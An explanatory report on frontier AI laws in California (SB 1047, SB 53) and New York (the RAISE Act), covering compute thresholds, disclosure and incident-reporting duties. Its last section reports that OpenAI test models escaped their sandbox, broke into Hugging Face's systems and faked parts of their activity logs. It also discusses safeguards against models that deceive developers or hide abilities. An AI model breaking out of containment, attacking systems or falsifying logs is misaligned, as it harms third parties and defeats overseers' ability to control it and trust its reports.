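# Frontier AI laws in California and New York: compute thresholds and public disclosure

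## Training compute as a legal line, and California's SB 1047 in 2024

California and New York regulate developers of "frontier" AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. New York's is the RAISE Act, which became law the same year and which the state amended in 2026. Both laws require developers to publish some information about how they manage catastrophic risks and to send other information to the state in confidence. Both also set the threshold for covered models at 10^26 operations of training compute. SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate it to tell whether the law covers that model.

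Much of this scheme was already in SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and Newsom vetoed that September. Most of the arguments for and against a compute threshold came up in the debate over that bill.

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication or one addition. Training compute is the total number of these operations that a developer uses to train a model. FLOP is often confused with FLOPS, the operations per second that chip makers use to quote speed.

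For language models there is a rule of thumb that gets close enough for most purposes:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or fragments of words in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those only the active parameters count.

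For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens of text, the rule gives 6 × (5×10^11) × (3.3×10^13), or 9.9×10^25 operations, just under the line. With 34 trillion tokens, the result is 1.02×10^26, just over it. Nobody would expect 3 percent more text to make a safe model dangerous. Any numerical line separates nearly identical cases, so this is a weak objection to this one, but classifying a model near the line requires fairly exact knowledge of its parameter and token counts.

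President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set 10^26 operations as the threshold for reporting to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Adding a price

SB 1047 combined the compute line with a cost test, whose result can change with chip prices even when the amount of computation stays the same. Suppose a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. Then 10^26 operations take 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At illustrative prices of $2 and $1.40 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million and $97 million respectively, so it passes a $100 million test only at the higher price. The crossover is at $1.44 per chip-hour. Faster chips at the same hourly price also lower the cost, because the run takes fewer chip-hours.

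If a model has to exceed both limits, falling prices raise the effective compute threshold even if the law doesn't change. At 70 cents an hour, a developer in this example could use about 2×10^26 operations before the cost reached $100 million.

The March 2024 version of Wiener's bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyzed, did not yet have a cost test. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model reasonably expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. The second clause would have covered a model of similar ability trained with less compute, though a developer might have struggled to know in advance whether it applied.

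By June, amendments had removed the benchmark clause and added the $100 million test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing that month, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold, so the bill would have covered no existing model. The analysts also warned that if the price of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models turned out to be dangerous, the Legislature might have to pass another law, because the bill gave no agency the power to change the dollar figure.

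Opponents of the bill also objected to this test. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) argued that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state, and that regulators would have a reason to go through companies' finances to check that nobody was secretly training a covered model. It also called it unfair to regulate a company permanently after one expensive run, when compute costs fall so fast that a competitor could train its own model on different terms six months later. The worry about secret training deserves more attention than it got, because a threshold that depends on a private number requires somebody to check the number. The coalition regarded that checking as a burden.

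### What the final bill covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled text that went to the governor, defined two kinds of "covered model". The first was a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The second was an existing covered model that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on additional data, with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning became a developer with its own duties.

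Both tests based the cost on average market prices for cloud computing at the start of the work, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so a company that owned its chips would have priced the run as if it had rented them. The company would have calculated the cost itself, and no clause required it to report the result to anyone.

The $10 million floor in the fine-tuning test would hardly have mattered at first. At the illustrative $2 an hour, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million, and the hourly price would have to drop below 48 cents before the floor excluded anybody. The compute threshold was the problem because, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed, fine-tuning can change a model with very little compute. According to leaked and possibly unreliable specifications, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens of text. OpenAI had said that its models'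 behavior begins to shift after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of that training text. A third party could therefore have altered a model considerably while staying far below the fine-tuning threshold, leaving the original developer answerable for the result. The committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety under those conditions.

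The enrolled version of SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating both compute thresholds by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force. The dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

### What the public would have seen

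The bill required the developer of a covered model to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparable disasters. Before training began, the developer needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

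The bill divided the resulting information between the public and the state's Attorney General:

| Information | Public | Attorney General |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | Redacted copy, with an update within 30 days of any material change | Redacted copy; unredacted copy on request |
| Annual audit report | Redacted copy | Redacted copy; unredacted copy on request |
| Compliance statement signed by a senior officer | None | Within 30 days of first release or use, then yearly |
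| Safety incidents | None | Report within 72 hours |
| Training compute and its cost | None | No filing required |

Developers could redact only to protect public safety, trade secrets or information already confidential under state or federal law. The protocols and audit reports held by the Attorney General were exempt from California's public records law, so a citizen could not have obtained the full versions from the state. The signed statements were to include the developer's own assessment of the harms its model might cause and of the risk that its protocol would fail to prevent them. The bill did not require anyone to publish this assessment, though it was arguably the most informative part of the scheme.

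Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, thought transparency was its main addition to existing law. His *Guide to SB 1047* listed among the benefits that the public would know when companies were training such models and could examine and replicate the safety tests. He was right that the public would learn about the training, though only indirectly. The bill required a developer to publish its protocol before it started training, so a company's first protocol would have shown that it expected to cross both thresholds. His claim about the tests went further than the enrolled text, which required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them and to keep the records for years, but not to publish them.

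SB 1047 also tied penalties to the cost of a model's training compute. Where a violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the bill would have let the Attorney General seek up to 10 percent of that cost, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the $139 million run above, the maximums would have been about $14 million and $42 million. The same figure would have determined both whether a company was covered and how much it might owe, but no provision required the company to publish it. Presumably the state would have obtained it in litigation, after something had gone wrong.

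### Who wanted what

The requirement to publish the protocols was added late. Under the June version, developers gave them to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and the public got only anonymized safety reports. In its "Support If Amended" letter of July 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declined to back the bill as it stood. It proposed abolishing the Division and having developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing one. Under this proposal, the state would not dictate what a protocol contained. Before any harm occurred, it would act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol or that misrepresented it, with an exception for imminent catastrophic risks. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

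Anthropic argued that safety testing was too new a science for fixed rules. The company had found many ambiguities when it first applied its own safety policy to a product launch, and it saw a substantial risk that state agencies would be wrong about what works. It also asked for 15 days to report an incident, instead of the bill's 72 hours.

Wiener amended the bill heavily on August 15, removing the Frontier Model Division and the penalty for perjury, among other changes (Bustamante, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, 2024). He kept the 72-hour deadline. Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in a second letter (2024) that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Amodei still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and he worried that badly run audits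 could lose their focus on safety. He praised the disclosure provisions with the fewest reservations. He wrote that several labs already had safety policies, but some companies had none, others had vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about its own.

In the same letter, Amodei pointed out that if companies only had to publish their practices, they could declare very weak ones and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He therefore wanted stronger incentives as well, such as liability. That seems right, and it applies to any law that relies mainly on publication.

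OpenAI opposed the bill on other grounds. In a letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon did not object to the compute threshold or to the publication of protocols. Wiener replied that the company had not criticized a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is a little too strong, since Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a state board, but that objection was about who should regulate, and he barely criticized the content of the rules.

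Meta had written in June, before the amendments. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected that the bill required companies to meet standards that did not exist and placed unrealistic obligations on those that release open-source models, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups or ban open sourcing. Google also sent Wiener a letter of concern, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents who feared the bill would hurt innovation.

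The opposition in Congress came from Wiener's own party. In an August 7 letter to him, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the evaluations developers would need to rule out critical harm did not yet exist. She also argued that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes while deepfakes and discrimination were already doing damage. She expected developers to stop releasing open models if they could be liable for what others did with them.

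Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) contains his fullest defense of the threshold. He wrote that the $100 million test deliberately excluded the vast majority of developers, because the largest models have the greatest potential for both benefit and harm. The companies concerned had already promised to test such models for dangerous capabilities, but he did not think the public should have to rely on unenforceable promises. On deepfakes, he listed separate bills then before the Legislature. He also corrected Lofgren on the shutdown requirement, which applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to models that others had downloaded.

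Lofgren and seven other California Democrats, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, then wrote to Newsom on August 15. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes a passage in which they called it unreasonable to expect developers to control completely what users do with their products. The amendments did not change their position. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) urged the Assembly's speaker to stop the bill, but they described its new public reporting requirements as "a positive change" that would enhance transparency. Disclosure was about the only part of SB 1047 that both Anthropic and the bill's opponents in Congress liked.

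### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said the central question was whether to regulate models based on the cost and number of computations needed to develop them or on the actual risks they pose. He feared that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of where people use a system, whether it makes critical decisions, or whether it handles sensitive data, and so would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. Unlike OpenAI, he accepted that California might have to act alone.

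The Assembly's analysts had already written in June that a 10^25 model might one day be dangerous and that 10^26 models might turn out to be harmless, and the agency's power to reset the compute figures was meant to deal with both possibilities. That power would have met Newsom's objection only in part. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to a tenth, the bill would not have covered a specialized model that cost $5 million to train, because the $100 million floor would still have applied. Newsom did not discuss that his preferred test, based on deployment, comes too late for the kind of safety plan SB 1047 required. The bill's duties began before training, when a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but has little idea who will use the model in a hospital or a power plant.

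The bill's three co-sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, responded to the veto the same day in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which also included a statement by Wiener. He complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He said the veto left companies that were building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble with public safety, because catastrophic threats might materialize quickly. These objections do not explain why compute is a good proxy for risk. The supporters' only argument on that point was still the one sentence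 about the largest models in Wiener's August letter.

In *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz did address the passage about small models, but he doubted that Newsom meant it, since Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill with a lower threshold or none. This is a persuasive reading of the politics, though a governor can make a sound argument for tactical reasons. The question of what compute measures was still open when Wiener said in his statement that he would return to the subject in the Legislature the following year, this time with the governor's AI safety working group.

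## What SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers publish and report, 2025 to March 2026

The month he issued the veto, Newsom asked three experts to advise California on AI policy: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version in June. SB 53 followed the group's advice fairly closely on disclosure but much less closely on thresholds.

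### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) called its approach "trust but verify". It argued that because developers know the most about their models, the state should have them publish what they know about the risks, and independent parties should be able to check it. Tobacco was one of its main precedents. Cigarette companies told the public that the science was uncertain even though their own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful. According to the report, publication alone would not have solved this, because companies can also mislead people about evidence that is already public. The report therefore favored protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, along with a system for reporting serious incidents. It took no position on any particular bill.

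Bommasani and colleagues thought training compute had practical advantages as a threshold. Developers can estimate it before they start training, and methods for counting it are fairly settled. But compute predicts risk poorly because it doesn't reflect how many people use a model or for what, and because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They concluded that a compute threshold should not stand alone and might work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. They also cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, since a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model. They wanted lawmakers to consider whether outsiders can measure the chosen quantity. Experience with an earlier AI law in New York suggested that a rule may have little effect if each company decides for itself whether it applies.

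### Two tiers of developer

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has many more duties.

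Revenue replaced SB 1047's training-cost test as the way to spare smaller companies, so chip prices no longer affect who is in scope. But revenue is an odd measure of a lab's resources, because a startup that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing stays in the lower tier however much compute it uses. A company whose revenue rises from $400 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 does not move to the higher tier until January 2027.

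SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 threshold, whereas SB 1047 had a separate, lower threshold for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt tasks and rewards good results. If a developer uses 9.9×10^25 operations for initial training, as in the 33-trillion-token example above, and then 5×10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.04×10^26, so the law covers the model even though neither stage crosses the threshold by itself. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer, because the definition is based on the computing power that company itself has used or intends to use.

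### What the public sees and what the state sees

| Published | Sent to the state in confidence | Not required |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (large developers) | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, every three months by default (large developers) | The training compute figure |
| Transparency report with seven basic items (all frontier developers) | Reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days (all frontier developers) | The full risk assessments |
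| Four risk summaries added to that report (large developers) | | An outside audit |

In its framework, a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

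A framework must address ten topics. It must cover which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, what safeguards the developer applies, how the developer reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and whether the developer brings in outside evaluators. It must also cover the security of unreleased models, the response to incidents, internal governance, the use of national and international standards, the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and how the developer updates the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

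SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, so a large developer can still declare very weak practices, as Amodei warned in 2024. The law does require the developer to follow whatever framework it publishes. This improves on voluntary policies, but it also gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little.

The seven basic items in the transparency report are the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Most companies would put these on a product page anyway. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold can comply without publishing anything about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and other steps they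 took under the framework. They can include all this in a system card, the technical document that labs tend to release with a new model.

The confidential reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing, a large developer sends summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including any it has not released. All frontier developers must report any of four kinds of critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries or the incident reports. From 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated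 information about the incidents.

A developer near the compute threshold has to calculate its training compute to know whether it has any of these duties. No provision requires it to publish the result or give it to the Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General.

### Redactions and penalties

Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see unredacted protocols on request. SB 53 has no such clause, so the state would presumably have to use its general investigative powers or go to court to obtain the unredacted documents. Developers don't have to explain leaving out the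 compute figure, because they were never required to publish it.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The $10 million maximum in some summaries of the bill comes from an earlier draft. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or file a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

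SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the seven items, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### How the bill shrank in 2025

The July draft was considerably stronger. According to a hearing analysis that month by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it covered every developer above 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, and required developers to publish their assessments of internal use. It also required them to disclose how much access outside evaluators got before release, whether those evaluators were independent, and how the developer limited what they could reveal. A developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons for doing so. The committee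 then proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million and annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

By September, the Legislature had dropped the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would also send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments instead of publishing them. In its second analysis, written for a September 11 hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) attributed the narrowing to the opposition's concerns. However, the Legislature broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering its threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

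Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn the labs' voluntary safety commitments into law and put every company under the same rules. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on September 8, three days after the last major amendments. The company had been lukewarm about SB 1047 but was the first large AI company to back this bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In a letter that the September analysis quotes, Anthropic praised the use of disclosure in place of "prescriptive technical mandates" and said the requirements would formalize what it and other labs already did. The bill therefore required little of Anthropic that was new. Anthropic's best argument for writing existing practice into law, and a good one, was that competition could otherwise tempt labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

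In an August letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules once they signed the European Union's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not name SB 53. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the code and was already committed to working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so it would have qualified almost immediately. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork of state rules, as Kwon had in 2024. Lehane's proposal tied compliance to a signature, which shows only that a company has agreed to do something, though there is a sensible case against making companies file the same information three times. The enacted law is much narrower.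 It lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard, but not the European code, in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if that standard is at least substantially equivalent.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it further. They cited the working group's DeepSeek example against the revenue threshold and argued that the law should focus on a model's risk, whatever the size of its developer. They had a point about the gap, although closing it would have put more companies under the heavier duties. They also argued that developers should not have to disclose trade secrets and other sensitive information at all, rather than having to redact it and justify the redaction. The Legislature kept the redaction rule, which lets readers see that something is missing. The associations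 also worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal the confidential filings, which seems a fair concern about any central store of such information. The law limits access to state personnel who need the information.

Another industry group, the Software & Information Industry Association, called the bill overly prescriptive and "untethered to measurable standards", in a statement carried by the Kiowa County Press. Both faults are hard to fix at once, and the second criticism applied more to SB 53. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill's "respect for technical reality", according to AI News' *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

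Others thought the bill had become too weak, and the Assembly committee's staff supplied much of the evidence for this view. The staff noted that the abandoned audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and that enforcement was much more lenient than under SB 1047. The September amendments also removed contractors, including outside testers and auditors, from the whistleblower protections. The remaining means of verification were mainly the ban on false statements, the incident reports, and protection for employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. The critics seem to be right on this point, because the final text relies far more on trust than the working group had advised.

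Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, partly because that bill covered only the largest models. SB 53 has the same compute threshold, so it also leaves out smaller models. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require another law. The main difference is in developers' duties, since SB 53 dropped SB 1047's bar on dangerous releases. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had outlined its compliance plan two weeks earlier, before any other major AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

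### New York's two versions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while SB 53 was still in committee. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, which was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 as enacted.

| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
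| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million in compute cost | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Bar on release | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| Training compute figure | Not required | Not required | Not required |

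The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included a rule on distilled models, which developers train using a larger model or its output. A compute threshold can miss these models because they can have abilities similar to the larger model's but take less compute to train. At the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 operations, so the bill could have covered a distilled model trained with about 1/28 of the compute in the main threshold. SB 53 has no comparable rule, so a distilled model of that size apparently falls outside it.

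The June bill also required large developers to publish a redacted safety protocol. State officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required, which would have let them see much more than SB 53 lets California officials see.

Industry groups fought the bill after it passed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul in June, the Kiowa County Press reported. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, argued more generally that many state AI bills risked exceeding the limits that courts have drawn from the Commerce Clause. The clause gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long read it as limiting state laws that discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily. This argument is stronger against a ban on releasing models than against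 a duty to publish documents. A lab that could not deploy a model in New York might have to change it for the whole country, while publishing a document for one state adds little burden in the other 49. The Supreme Court had also made such challenges harder in 2023, when it rejected one against California's rules on pork from out-of-state farms.

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment reached the legislature on January 6, 2026, passed its second chamber on March 11, and became law when Hochul signed it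 on March 27, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It replaced the entire original article, removed the ban on dangerous releases and the distillation rule, and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent.

The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It adopts, mostly word for word, California's definitions, two tiers of developer, ten framework topics, seven basic items, four risk summaries and redaction rule. But a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. The California law lacks that phrase, and the difference may matter.

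New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A company that operates in both states will usually have to tell New York well before its California report is due. New York's reports go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. The same office must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, whereas in California the developer can set a different schedule itself.

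Large frontier developers must also file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, contacts and major owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a stake of at least 5 percent. Developers must renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will show who considers themselves a large frontier developer but not which models qualify them.

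Neither version of New York's law requires anyone to disclose training compute to the public or the state. The amended version leaves more room to add such a requirement than California's law does. The filed statement must contain whatever information the office requires, and the office may consider further reporting or publication duties that serve safety and transparency. A rule requiring developers to report each model's training compute seems to fit within those powers, so the office could adopt one without new legislation.

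## The first year of SB 53 and the incidents it did not cover, 2026

SB 53 had been in force for less than six weeks when a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework, which explains how it manages severe risks. At that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

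OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

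OpenAI had explained its reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model. The critics have a good point about the timing, because an explanation given at release cannot constrain the decision to release. A company that finds its framework unclear can amend it and publish its reasons beforehand. SB 53's good-faith exemption might not help OpenAI much either, because it protects statements, and the main allegation was that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework.

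The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Only that office can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could not sue. But the group could make a specific accusation, because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report, and anyone could compare them. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" under a law that lets each company choose its own plan and change it as needed. Other companies' lawyers may have concluded that their companies should write looser frameworks.

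### Four kinds of incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, use the same definition. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) ruled out the first three kinds and doubted that the fourth applied.

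| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
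| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Disputed |

The fourth kind of incident has three elements. First, the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have done this, or might simply have used every available means to complete their task. In July, outsiders didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they did. An outside investigation published in late August found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. That makes this element much easier to satisfy than it looked in July.

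Second, the deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this as excluding incidents in the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the text supports their reading. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to see whether models would deceive the company and attack a real business.

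The third element is the hardest to meet, because the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An official could reasonably have found that the breach did or did not. Arnold and Llerena thought it too remote from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and noted that most improvements in a model's abilities raise its potential for harm somewhat. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that escape their developer's control, and OpenAI's models had just done both on a small scale.

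At an Assembly hearing on August 10, before investigators published their findings about the logs, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident was not reportable. The hearing's background paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarized the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the only category that might have applied.

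The fourth category is circular. A developer has to know whether its model deceived it, and how much the risk has grown, before it owes the state a report, but one purpose of reporting is to find these things out. Arnold and Llerena would instead have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behavior or a security failure, even if nobody has been harmed. This would produce many more reports, but they argue that the burden on companies would be small because existing laws require little more than a date and a short summary. That is true of brief notices, but Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to have the power to demand details afterwards, which would mean more work for companies.

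### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Wiener told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have covered the incident, citing several ways the state could have invoked the bill. His view is reasonable given the bill's enrolled text, which defined reportable incidents to include a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Both descriptions fit the July events well. Neither required injury or deception, and the definition had no exception for evaluations.

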